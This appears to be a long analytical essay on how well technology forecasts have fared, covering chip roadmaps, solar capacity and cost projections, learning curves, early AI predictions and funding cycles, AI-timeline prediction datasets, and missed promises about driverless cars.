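To shrink components, a chip maker needs better lenses, purer chemicals and new machines from other companies, all at about the same time. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (Lécuyer, 2020) argues that this is why Moore and his closest associates promoted the law so heavily and set up national and later international roadmaps. The roadmaps set out what the industry would need in each future year, such as how narrow the finest lines on a chip would have to be.

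Suppose a toolmaker must spend $100 million on a machine that will earn $200 million if everyone else is ready, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the others will be ready, its expected income is $60 million and it should not build the machine. If a roadmap raises its estimate to 80 per cent, its expected income is $160 million and it should build. Its decision to build then makes the next supplier more confident. Van Lente and Rip described similar pressure among membrane researchers, but chip makers also had a numerical target to meet by a particular year.

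Companies that fell behind lost business to competitors. Around 1980, most American firms tried ambitious new techniques for the next generation of memory chips and ran into delays. Mollick argues that in earlier years the whole generation would have arrived late. But Japanese firms, whose government had put a quarter of a billion dollars into a joint research programme, upgraded their existing designs and reached the market almost two years before most of their American rivals. By 1983 they had three-quarters of the world market for these chips.

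### How much did the expectation cause?

Moore later said his law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress" (quoted in van Gerven, *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*). But the law's influence cannot explain the first decade of progress. By 1975 chips had improved about a thousandfold since 1965 without a roadmap, and Moore told Mollick that even then he did not think anybody was planning a business around his forecasts.

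Physics made Moore's forecast much easier to meet. Moore pointed out in 1965 that smaller circuits could run faster without producing more heat per unit of area, and that chip makers did not need fundamental research to increase the number of working chips. Demand also helped, because computer makers bought almost all the memory that factories could produce.

The roadmaps these companies followed also showed processor speeds climbing much further, but speeds levelled off in the mid-2000s at a few billion cycles per second because faster chips overheated. The number of transistors kept growing. Intel had as much reason as anyone to keep pace, yet its 10-nanometre generation reached volume production about three years late, in 2019.

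Shared expectations could not overcome a physical limit, but they probably helped suppliers coordinate and brought some advances forward by years. Nobody can say exactly how many years, because there is no comparison chip industry that developed without Moore's law. MacKenzie complained in the 1990s that almost no published research had examined what caused the pattern, because scholars treated it as natural.

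### Solar forecasts that were too low

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, regularly projects how much solar capacity the world will add, measured in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts of output in full sun. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* discusses a well-known graph of these projections by the researcher Auke Hoekstra. Each year the agency raised its starting point to match the latest installations, then projected that annual additions would stay almost flat.

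The forecasts in the table come from the news site Pulse and the trade publication PV Tech, including the latter's *IEA upgrades renewables forecast as solar PV continues to break new records*. The results for 2022 and 2024 are calculated from growth figures in GreentechLead's *Global Solar Market Hits Record 664 GW in 2025*.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast of annual additions | Result |
|---|---|---|
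| IEA, early 2016 | About 50 GW, with growth levelling out in 2017 | 109 GW in 2019 |
| Wood Mackenzie, 2019 | A peak of 120–125 GW through 2024 | About 595 GW in 2024 |
| IEA, 2020 | Just over 90 GW in 2020 | About 135 GW |
| IEA, 2021 | 162 GW in 2022 | About 244 GW |

The agency can be partly excused because the lines in Hoekstra's graph were conditional forecasts, like the American fusion plan. They assumed that governments would carry out the policies they had already announced, and governments then adopted stronger ones. But this does not excuse the agency's short-range market forecasts, which were supposed to describe what would happen. Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’: IEA raises growth forecast for wind and solar* (2021) found that the agency had raised its forecast for 2021 by nearly 40 per cent in a year, partly because the pandemic had done less damage than it feared.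 Commercial forecasters did no better. According to PV Tech, the research company BloombergNEF admitted that its solar forecasts had almost always been close to the eventual figure or well below it.

The world added 634 GW of solar capacity in 2025 according to the IEA, 664 GW according to SolarPower Europe's *New report* (2026) and about 698 GW according to IEA PVPS's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Total capacity is now about 3,000 GW, and solar panels supply 9 per cent of the world's electricity.

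In 2026 forecasts seem to have been too high rather than too low. *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports that the IEA now expects 547 GW of new solar capacity this year, a fall of 14 per cent. BloombergNEF expects 556 GW, although it was still forecasting 649 GW in August. The main reason for the fall is that China now makes solar producers sell their electricity on the open market, at far lower prices than before. The IEA expects 632 GW in 2030, another flat forecast. Raising this forecast to correct for the agency's past errors would mean assuming that Chinese demand will recover and that crowded grids can absorb the extra power.

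### Learning curves

In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft manufacturing, found that the cost of an aeroplane fell in a regular way as a factory built more of them. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) describes the relationship as a power law. If C₁ is the cost of the first unit and x is the number made so far, the cost of the next one is:

C = C₁ × x⁻ᵇ

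The larger b is, the faster the cost falls. Each doubling of x cuts the cost by the same share, 1 − 2⁻ᵇ, which is called the learning rate. Suppose a panel costs $100 after factories have made 1 GW of panels, and the learning rate is 20 per cent. It will cost $80 after 2 GW, $64 after 4 GW and about $51 after 8 GW. After ten doublings, or 1,024 GW, it will cost about $11.

The cost of installing large solar plants fell by 88 per cent between 2010 and 2025 (Kizhakedath, 2026, *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010*). Capacity grew from about 40 GW to 2,393 GW, on a narrower count than the one above. That is nearly six doublings, so the learning rate was about 30 per cent for each doubling. This correlation doesn't prove that experience caused the whole fall. Cheaper panels also attract more buyers, and some of the improvement came from research and cheaper materials.

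### Trend rules against experts

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested rules of this kind in *Statistical basis for predicting technological progress*. They collected cost and production figures for 62 technologies. For various past dates, they fitted each rule to the data available by then and compared its forecasts with what happened next. According to the summary quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. Moore's law here means that cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, however much factories produce.

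The two rules were nearly tied because production usually grew at a steady rate. If production doubles every two years, a 20 per cent fall in cost per doubling is the same as a 20 per cent fall every two years. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) also found that when one rule missed badly, the other usually missed by a similar amount in the same direction. Agreement between the two rules is therefore only weak evidence that a forecast is right.

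Solar power may soon show whether Wright's law or Moore's law forecasts costs better. The IEA expects about 3,600 GW of additions between 2026 and 2031, or roughly 600 GW a year (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). At that pace, total capacity will take about five years to double, twice as long as it did on average between 2010 and 2025. Over those five years, Wright's law with a 30 per cent learning rate predicts that costs will fall by 30 per cent, while Moore's law, extended from the past fifteen years, predicts a fall of about 50 per cent.

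Long forecasts are much less reliable than short ones under either rule. Nagy and colleagues reported that the square root of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, grew by about 2.5 per cent a year, so that error roughly quadruples when the forecast period doubles.

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared such rules with expert elicitation, in which researchers ask specialists for a best guess and a range of likely values. Meng and colleagues checked past forecasts for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. The trend models came closer on the whole, and their ranges contained the true cost much more often. Both the experts and the models overestimated the costs of almost all the technologies.

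The experts' pessimism contrasts with Roco's cancer forecast and Helion's deadlines. One possible reason is that specialists answering a cost survey do not need to raise money with their answers. Experts may also be more useful when researchers ask them to describe a technology rather than forecast its cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much it must be adapted for each customer, and researchers then estimate the learning rate from similar technologies. When its developers tested the method on solar and wind power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83 to 100 per cent of actual costs.

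### When to trust a trend

Chips and solar panels had several advantages over fusion. Transistor counts and panel prices were easy to check, and the figures went back many years. Factories made the same product millions of times, so engineers could try a small change, see within weeks whether it worked and copy it everywhere. A fusion company may need years to build each machine.

Chips and solar panels also had buyers at every stage. The American military and the Apollo moon programme bought chips when they were expensive, and computer makers bought them as they became cheaper. Solar panels went first to satellites and remote sites. Later, Germany guaranteed owners a high price for solar electricity, partly because its politicians expected large orders to make panels cheaper. The orders did help to lower prices, so the expectation partly fulfilled itself. Fusion has no equivalent early market,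 because nobody will buy a power station that doesn't fully work.

These conditions do not guarantee a steady trend, as the cost of DNA sequencing showed. New technologies are even harder to forecast. *The structure of technological learning* warns that learning rates are hard to estimate early on, and that reasonable models can give very different forecasts even when they use the same rate.

A more serious objection is that people often choose which trends to cite after seeing which ones held. Suppose 200 engineers in 1965 had each drawn a line through five data points for a different product, and ten of the lines had stayed accurate for decades by luck. People would now remember only those ten. This does not make Moore's forecasts less accurate, since he published them in advance, but it is a reason to expect less from new extrapolations, including those of AI capability.

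The history of Moore's law is also messier than the law suggests. Mollick found that Moore's 1975 graph had no chips from 1965 to 1968, because those on sale fell below the trend. Moore had a reason to omit them, since he wanted to show the most complex chips that manufacturers could make economically. But his Intel co-founder Robert Noyce reprinted the graph in 1977 as if it showed chips in general. The doubling time for memory chips was about 26 months, but the popular press settled on 18, and none of the writers Mollick asked could say where that number came from.

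Nagy and colleagues reduced the problem by testing the same rules on 62 technologies, but they could include only those with long records of cost and production. Companies rarely keep such records for products that fail early. Fusion electricity could not have been in their data, because nobody has sold any.

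## Artificial intelligence before 2000: early predictions and withdrawn funding

The first people to forecast machine intelligence had only a handful of computer programs to go on, most of them a year or two old, whereas forecasters of solar panel prices have decades of figures. Researchers launched artificial intelligence as a field at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. By the end of 1957, two attendees had predicted what it would achieve and by when.

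### Simon and Newell's list

Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and the programmer Clifford Shaw had written a program that searched for proofs of theorems in logic. On 14 November 1957 Simon described such work at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America, whose members applied mathematics to problems such as factory scheduling. Simon and Newell (1958) published the speech as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. They admitted that successful programs of this kind were "still very few", but expected that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

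That claim has no date, but Simon expected four others to come true within ten years. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints all four predictions.

| Prediction for 1967 | Result |
|---|---|
| "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion" | 30 years late: IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| "a digital computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | 29 years late, if the Robbins conjecture counts as important: a program settled this old question in algebra in 1996 |
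| Critics will find "considerable aesthetic value" in music written by a computer | No agreed date: in 1997 an American concert audience took a program's imitation of Bach for the real thing, but an audience is not a panel of critics |
| "most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs" or of statements about them | Not met |

The chess prediction is the easiest to score, although Deep Blue never held the official title. The victory came after 40 years instead of ten. Many early researchers were also wrong about what such a victory would mean, since Deep Blue could only play chess. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes a 1983 account of their belief that whoever got to the essence of great chess would have found the core of human thought.

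### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon also predicted that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date the prediction to 1965, when he published *The Shape of Automation*, but Muehlhauser traced it to a 1960 essay. The deadline was therefore 1980 rather than 1985. The forecast failed on both dates, and in 2026 there is still no machine that can do all the manual work that people do.

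Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant machines as generally able as people, because the same passage says people would keep a comparative advantage in many jobs. But Simon could consistently believe that machines would be able to do everything and that people would still have work, because a person can have a comparative advantage without being better at anything. Suppose a machine can process 100 invoices or tend two gardens in a day, while a person can process five invoices or tend one garden. The machine is better at both jobs, but each garden it tends leaves 50 invoices unprocessed, while each garden the person tends leaves only five, so the person should do the gardening.

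The essay's economic predictions have proved more accurate. The economist Richard Langlois found that they "hold up remarkably well" (Langlois, 2002, *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*). Simon expected people to keep their advantage over machines in flexible problem-solving, using their hands and senses, and moving over rough ground. But in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM), the historian Thomas Haigh quotes a less accurate forecast from 1960, in which Simon said that more people would become "mahouts and wheelbarrow pushers" (a mahout drives elephants) and fewer would be scientists and executives. In the United States, the share of managers and professionals rose instead.

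### The forecast Minsky disowned

In November 1970 *Life* magazine published *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article about a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. In it, Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), supposedly said that "in from three to eight years" there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, then educate itself to genius level within months. Darrach reported that many other researchers found this timetable wishful and that a common reply was "give us 15 years". No such machine existed by 1978, the latest date in the first forecast, or by 1985, the date in the second.

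Minsky denied having said it, wrote a long rebuttal and later called the quotation "made up". Darrach's article does contain errors, such as misspelling the name of the robot, Shakey, and calling the mathematician Alan Turing "Ronald". Darrach describes following the robot down a corridor, but Bert Raphael, one of the project's leaders, said the team was changing computers throughout the visit and never demonstrated anything.

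Minsky's account of his own caution is harder to check. He remembered agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to 400 years. The earliest record Muehlhauser found of either man giving such a range is from 1977, after the optimism had faded. In 1967 Minsky wrote under his own name that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 30 years, that forecast failed in 1997, so his record is poor even without the *Life* quotation.

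In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed in print that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years. If we treat these as the same event, the date moved back 16 years in eight. That is a slippage of two years per year, slightly worse than that of the American fusion programme between 1976 and 1990.

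### How many researchers agreed?

Muehlhauser concluded that excitement about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people often exaggerate how extreme and widespread it was. Most early papers gave no dates, and researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had attended the Dartmouth workshop, wrote in 1963 that machines cleverer than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man*, warned readers of *Fortune* about the "colossal job that remains to be done".

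The only early survey dates from 1972, when 67 British and American computer scientists estimated how long it would take to build a system with adult human intelligence. About 27 per cent said 20 years or less, 32 per cent between 20 and 50 years, and 42 per cent more than 50. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* gives the median as 50 years, later than in most modern surveys. But the questionnaire seems to have offered no choice between 20 and 50, so the median respondent might have chosen 35 if it had been an option. Either way, about three-quarters of the respondents expected it to take longer than Simon or Minsky had predicted.

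The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised the optimists in a 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that early successes on simple problems did not show that the same methods would work on harder ones. AI researchers mostly ignored or misrepresented the report. Muehlhauser found it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons, and thinks that after 40 hours of study at the time he would probably have been closer to the sceptics than to Simon. He admits he can't be sure, because he already knew what had happened when he read Dreyfus.

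At a public discussion in 1961, McCarthy told John Pierce, a sceptical research director at Bell Labs, that his picture of computing was almost completely false. Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted". He soon influenced funding as chair of the committee that ended most American work on machine translation.

### Military money and two critical reports

The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the Dartmouth workshop, but the American military paid for most of the research that followed. Simon and Newell worked with RAND, a research organisation set up to support the Air Force. In the 1960s the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) became the main sponsor and gave large sums to MIT and Stanford. According to Haigh, they did not have to compete formally for the money or commit to specific results. AI had few commercial uses, so researchers had to persuade a few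 rich sponsors that great success was near.

In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English with a vocabulary of 250 words. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, said machine translation might be a reality in several important fields within three to five years. The prospect appealed to the military and intelligence agencies, which had many Russian documents to read.

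The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation sponsored Pierce's committee to check on progress in machine translation. In 1966 it reported that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". It also found no shortage of human translators. The government then cancelled its funding for translation projects, according to a standard AI textbook that Muehlhauser quotes. Shannon had written three years earlier that a good translation program would need some notion of what the text meant. Free programs that give a usable translation of most texts became common in the 2000s and 2010s, about 50 years after the demonstration.

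Britain's Science Research Council had supported Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, where researchers hoped to create a general science of machine intelligence. In 1973 the council published a report on the field by James Lighthill, an applied mathematician. Lighthill supported practical work on industrial automation and research on the brain, but opposed the ambitious work meant to connect the two. He argued that programs that solved small puzzles would fail on larger ones because the number of possibilities grows too fast. If a robot has ten possible actions at each step, a five-step plan has 100,000 versions and a 15-step plan has a quadrillion. The government later ended support for AI research at all but two universities.

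Haigh says the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing Michie's money. This makes it a poor independent assessment of the field, but its argument about large problems was sound, and American researchers were reaching similar conclusions.

Many histories describe 1974 to 1980 as the first "AI winter", when money and interest dried up. Haigh disputes this. Membership of the main American society for AI specialists rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, which is good evidence of growing interest but does not measure research budgets. In 1973 Congress barred ARPA from funding research without a direct military purpose, and Haigh accepts that this may have hurt the leading laboratories. The restriction had more to do with the Vietnam War than with any missed prediction about AI.

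### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

Researchers attracted the next wave of funding with a narrower promise, the expert system. This is a program that applies rules taken from human specialists, such as "if the patient has this symptom and that test result, suspect this infection". Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, a former student of Simon's, claimed that a program with a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional. Companies liked the idea because specialists were scarce and expensive.

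The showpiece expert system was XCON, which the Digital Equipment Corporation used to work out which parts a customer's computer needed. It started with 480 rules, and the company said that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that by 1989 the company employed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems. If each cost $100,000 a year, upkeep came to about $6 million, which it could easily afford. But a smaller firm that saved $400,000 and needed five such people would have lost money. Most customers could not build the skills they needed, and the market collapsed around the end of the 1980s.

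Other governments joined in partly because Japan had done so. In 1981 Japan's trade ministry announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that would reason from stored knowledge and converse in ordinary language. Its goals included a translation system with a 100,000-word vocabulary and 90 per cent accuracy. The government spent roughly $400 million between 1982 and 1992. Researchers built working computers with hundreds of processors and a programming language to run on them, but the machines did not converse or translate as planned. Meanwhile, ordinary computers had become so fast and cheap that special hardware was much less necessary. The ministry let the project run its full term, then gave the software away and did not fund a successor on the same scale.

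Feigenbaum used the Japanese plan to campaign for American spending, much as nanotechnology's advocates later used foreign budgets. In 1983 DARPA, formerly ARPA, began the Strategic Computing Initiative and promised Congress military applications, including a self-driving vehicle. The agency abandoned the vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its computing money towards fast numerical calculation. Britain's Alvey programme, also a response to Japan, had restored some of the AI funding that the government cut after Lighthill's report.

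Some of the strongest warnings came from inside the field, as MacKenzie's certainty trough would predict. In 1982 Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, recalled that when money was short, researchers had become "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Two years later Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which, within five years, the self-driving vehicles and the Fifth Generation project failed, start-ups closed and researchers renamed their projects to avoid the words "artificial intelligence". McDermott called this unlikely, but much of it happened.

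Muehlhauser found that the excitement of the 1980s was mainly about useful, narrow programs, so this collapse does not count as a failed forecast of human-level AI. The largest collection of published forecasts contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, and none of them relied on expert systems.

### The collected predictions

Researchers assembled that collection for the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, found 95 predictions in it that gave a date for human-level AI, and reduced each to a single year. About a third of those years fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction. One popular explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the work seem important but too far away for anyone to check during the forecaster's career. Armstrong and Sotala found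 no support for another theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Their most quoted finding was that experts did no better than anyone else. Of 62 predictions by experts, 21 fell in the 16-to-25-year range, as did 13 of 33 by non-experts, and the 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. But the comparison rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the spreadsheet did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model, so some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post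 with the same title and noted that Grace could find the mistake because the data were public.

Grace published new figures from Armstrong, who had divided the forecasters by occupation. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* removed duplicates and other doubtful entries, leaving 65 predictions, and calculated median dates for the same groups. In the table, AGI researchers are those working specifically on general intelligence.

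| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years | Median date in predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups clearly differ, although some contain only a handful of people. We cannot yet tell which group is most accurate, because most of the predicted dates have not arrived. People may choose to work on AGI because they think it is near, and those who work on it also have more to gain from saying so. AI Impacts found that people who volunteered public predictions gave dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys, which suggests that collections of public statements overrepresent optimists.

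The new analysis also supported part of the usual story about the pioneers. All six predictions from before 1980 gave waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability of all six doing so would be 1 in 64. But several of the six came from people who knew each other and worked from the same few programs, so they are not six independent pieces of evidence.

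### What follows from the old failures

All 15 forecasts of human-level machine intelligence whose dates had passed by 2012 were wrong, which was inevitable because no such machine existed yet. Every expired forecast of a computer beating the world chess champion had also failed by 1996, the year before Deep Blue did it. We therefore cannot use the number of failed forecasts to estimate how long the remaining wait will be.

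The failures are better evidence about the method Simon and Minsky used, which was to look at a few impressive programs and judge how hard the remaining problems would be. Both were among the best-informed people in the world, and they badly underestimated the difficulty. Conversable Economist concludes that past overoptimism does not prove today's optimism is baseless, but that people excited about progress in their own field may understate what remains. This is a good reason to doubt any expert who offers a date based on personal judgement alone.

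A common reply is that the pioneers had no measured trend to extrapolate, whereas forecasters since 2020 have had years of test results. Chess shows how much a measured trend can improve a forecast. In 1967 MIT's program Mac Hack played in human tournaments and earned a rating of about 1,500. Darrach's article said that Mac Hack would probably "master the masters" in four or five years. In 1983 the program Belle reached about 2,250, a gain of roughly 47 points a year. The world champion was rated about 2,800, so a straight line through the two programs' ratings would have predicted a computer victory around 1995. That prediction would have been two years too early, compared with 30 years for Simon's guess.

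This example favors extrapolation, because we already know that progress in chess stayed steady. It also gives a date only for chess. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the AI scientist David Waltz, who between them made the three forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, did extrapolate from a trend. They projected the growth in computing power until it matched their estimates of the brain's. Computing power grew much as they expected, but that could give a date for human-level AI only if computing power was all that researchers lacked. Armstrong and Sotala make the same objection, that people can often predict the result of steady work but not when somebody will have a new idea. They point out that mathematicians seldom try to predict when somebody will solve a famous problem such as the Riemann hypothesis.

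The reply about trends is therefore strong when the forecast is about what was measured, such as a chess rating or a test score a few years ahead. It is much weaker for a claim like Simon's about "any work that a man can do", because forecasters would also have to show that the tests cover all that work, including manual jobs such as gardening.

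## Driverless cars: missed dates and a working service

In October 2022 Ford explained to investors why it was giving up on cars that need no driver. It said the industry had put an estimated $100 billion or more into them, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*. Several company leaders had promised such cars by dates that had already passed. Four years later one company, Waymo, gives more than half a million rides a week with nobody at the wheel.

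### What company leaders promised

In September 2012, California governor Jerry Brown rode to Google's headquarters in a self-driving Toyota Prius and signed a law on testing such cars. According to the Mountain View Voice (2012), Google co-founder Sergey Brin told the audience, "You can count on one hand the number of years" before people would experience self-driving cars. *California governor signs driverless cars bill* (Chea, 2012) reports that Brin also predicted at the event that the cars would be commercially available within a decade.

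Google's project became Waymo, which opened driverless rides to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. That was three years after the deadline in one report of Brin's prediction that afternoon, and two years before the deadline in the other. The table uses the earlier deadline.

| Speaker and date | Promise | Due | What happened | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, September 2012 | People can experience it within a number of years you can count "on one hand" | 2017 | Public rides near Phoenix from October 2020 | 3 years |
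| Elon Musk, Tesla, October 2015 | "full autonomy in about three years" | 2018 | Some rides in Austin without a supervisor in the car from January 2026 | 7 years, for a limited service |
| Ford, August 2016 | A "high-volume, fully autonomous" car working as a taxi | 2021 | Ford never opened a driverless service | |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Driverless cars provide "the majority of Lyft rides" | 2021 | Not met | |
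| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Private car ownership will "all but end" in major US cities | 2025 | Not met | |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Tesla gave no such demonstration by then | |
| Dan Ammann, General Motors (GM), November 2017 | Ready "at large scale in the most complex environments" | 2019 | GM's subsidiary Cruise opened a small service in San Francisco in 2022 and lost its permits in 2023 | 2 years, for a small service |
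| Elon Musk, Tesla, April 2019 | "over a million robotaxis on the road" | 2020 | Tesla had registered fewer than 2,000 in Texas, its main market, by December 2026 | |

Looking only at the delays makes the forecasts seem better than they were, because what arrived was usually much smaller than promised. Slides from Lyft forecast a billion electric driverless rides a year by 2025. Waymo's half a million rides a week come to about 26 million a year, or 2.6 per cent of Lyft's figure.

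Ammann's promise was a conditional forecast. The full sentence, quoted by SupplyChainBrain, began "if we continue on the current rate of change". Nobody outside the company could check that rate. The headline of The Star's *GM plans large-scale launch of self-driving cars in US cities in 2019* (2017) omits the condition and keeps only the date. Ammann, by then running Cruise, dropped the deadline in 2019 (Urbanism Next's *GM's Cruise Rolls Back its Target for Self-Driving Cars*).

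Musk, who also makes forecasts about AGI, kept renewing his forecast for self-driving cars. In July 2020 he was confident that Tesla would finish the basic functions of full autonomy that year. In July 2023 he expected full self-driving "later this year", while admitting that he had been wrong before. The predicted date had slipped by three years in three years.

### Why rare events took so long

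Engineers fairly quickly taught cars to stay in a lane, stop at lights and follow other traffic. Google said that by the day of Brown's visit, its dozen cars had driven themselves more than 300,000 miles without an accident. But Brin said a human driver had to step in for safety about once every 50,000 miles. Based on figures in Waymo's own later analysis, comparable human drivers have an injury crash about once every 264,000 miles. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because many of the situations in which a driver stepped in would not have ended in a crash anyway, but they suggest that the cars of 2012 were far from safe on their own.

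The remaining problems were hard to find because each was rare. If there are a thousand kinds of strange event, such as a mattress falling off a lorry, and each happens once in ten million miles, a car will meet one every 10,000 miles on average. After 300,000 miles, a test fleet will have met about 30 such events and will still not have met about 97 per cent of the kinds.

Two accidents illustrate such events. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. Investigators found that Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crossings, and that the software kept changing its classification of her. In October 2023 another driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. The car then began to pull over, which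 is usually the right thing to do after a crash, and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it.

Proving that a car is safe takes even longer than making it safe. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year and about 40,000 people die on their roads, or one for every 80 million miles. At that rate, a driverless car would average three deaths in 240 million miles, and would have about a 5 per cent chance (e⁻³) of causing none. A company would need roughly 240 million miles without a death to show, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, that its car was safer. Ford planned to have about 30 test cars by the end of 2016. If each had driven 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would have needed 160 years. Engineers also keep changing the software, so miles driven with earlier versions count for less.

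Company leaders knew about this problem. Musk said in a 2017 talk that a car that worked 99.9 per cent of the time would not be good enough to sleep in, and in the same answer he predicted that people would be able to sleep in a driverless car in about two years. The Information reported in 2018 that a person with direct knowledge of Cruise's technology expected wide use in major cities to take about a decade, because the cars had to handle "countless individual scenarios". The insider's forecast has so far been much more accurate than Ammann's. This fits MacKenzie's certainty trough, though one leaked opinion is weak evidence for a theory.

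### What the promises did in the meantime

GM bought Cruise in 2016 for more than $1 billion (Fortune, 2017) and agreed to invest $500 million in Lyft (Los Angeles Times, *Lyft president predicts a driverless future, says Tesla has it all wrong*, 2016). Ford announced that it had bought an Israeli software firm and promised to double its Silicon Valley staff, according to the announcement reprinted in Electrek's *Ford announces plans for fully autonomous cars in high-volume available in 2021* (2016). Ford also invested $75 million in Velodyne, which makes laser sensors. Electrek observed that Ford's 2021 date was in line with most of the car industry's. As in van Lente's membrane case, each company's commitment made it riskier for the others to wait.

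Ford committed $1 billion to the start-up Argo AI in 2017. Volkswagen later added $1 billion in cash and a subsidiary valued at $1.6 billion. In theory, the expected returns were large enough to justify these investments. Ammann told investors that one self-driving car might eventually bring in several hundred thousand dollars over its life. Traffic Technology Today reports that GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, predicted that Cruise could make $50 billion a year by 2030.

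Legislators also acted early. California was the third state to pass a law on self-driving cars, and Google had helped to pass the earlier ones in Nevada and Florida (International Business Times). California's law required the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to write rules by January 2015, more than five years before the public could ride in a driverless car anywhere. A trade group of car makers complained that the state was moving too fast. The early start proved useful because the department already had a working permit system when the 2023 accident happened. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information.

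Tesla collected money directly from its customers for software that did not yet exist. In October 2016 it announced that all its new cars had the hardware to drive themselves, and began selling the software as an option called Full Self-Driving Capability for $3,000 on top of another paid package. A small group of drivers received a test version in October 2020, and the remaining North American buyers got it in November 2022. Someone who bought the option at the start and sold the car after six years might never have received the software.

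The driver must still watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla has added "Supervised" to the product's name, which describes the software more accurately but changes the goal, as nanotechnology's promoters changed theirs. Investors who sued over Musk's statements lost in 2024, when a judge accepted that the statements were "corporate puffery", too vague for anyone to rely on. But Musk's forecast of "next year for sure" was about as specific as such forecasts get.

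### Waymo in late 2026

Most of Waymo's business is in California. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculates from state data that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September. The cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger, so each paid mile has to cover the cost of almost two. The number of rides shows that people want the service, but not that it makes money.

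Waymo reports that its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries over 271 million miles than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance, a reduction of 82 per cent (Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026)). That implies about 185 such crashes instead of about 1,026. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, notes that the gap is wider for pedestrians and cyclists, but cautions that the results depend on the method.

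The company chose that method, so an outside check is valuable. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars and 4.06 for human drivers. The two percentages differ partly because the studies counted different kinds of crash. Neither study covers enough miles for a firm comparison of deaths, since at the national rate human drivers would kill only three or four people in 271 million miles.

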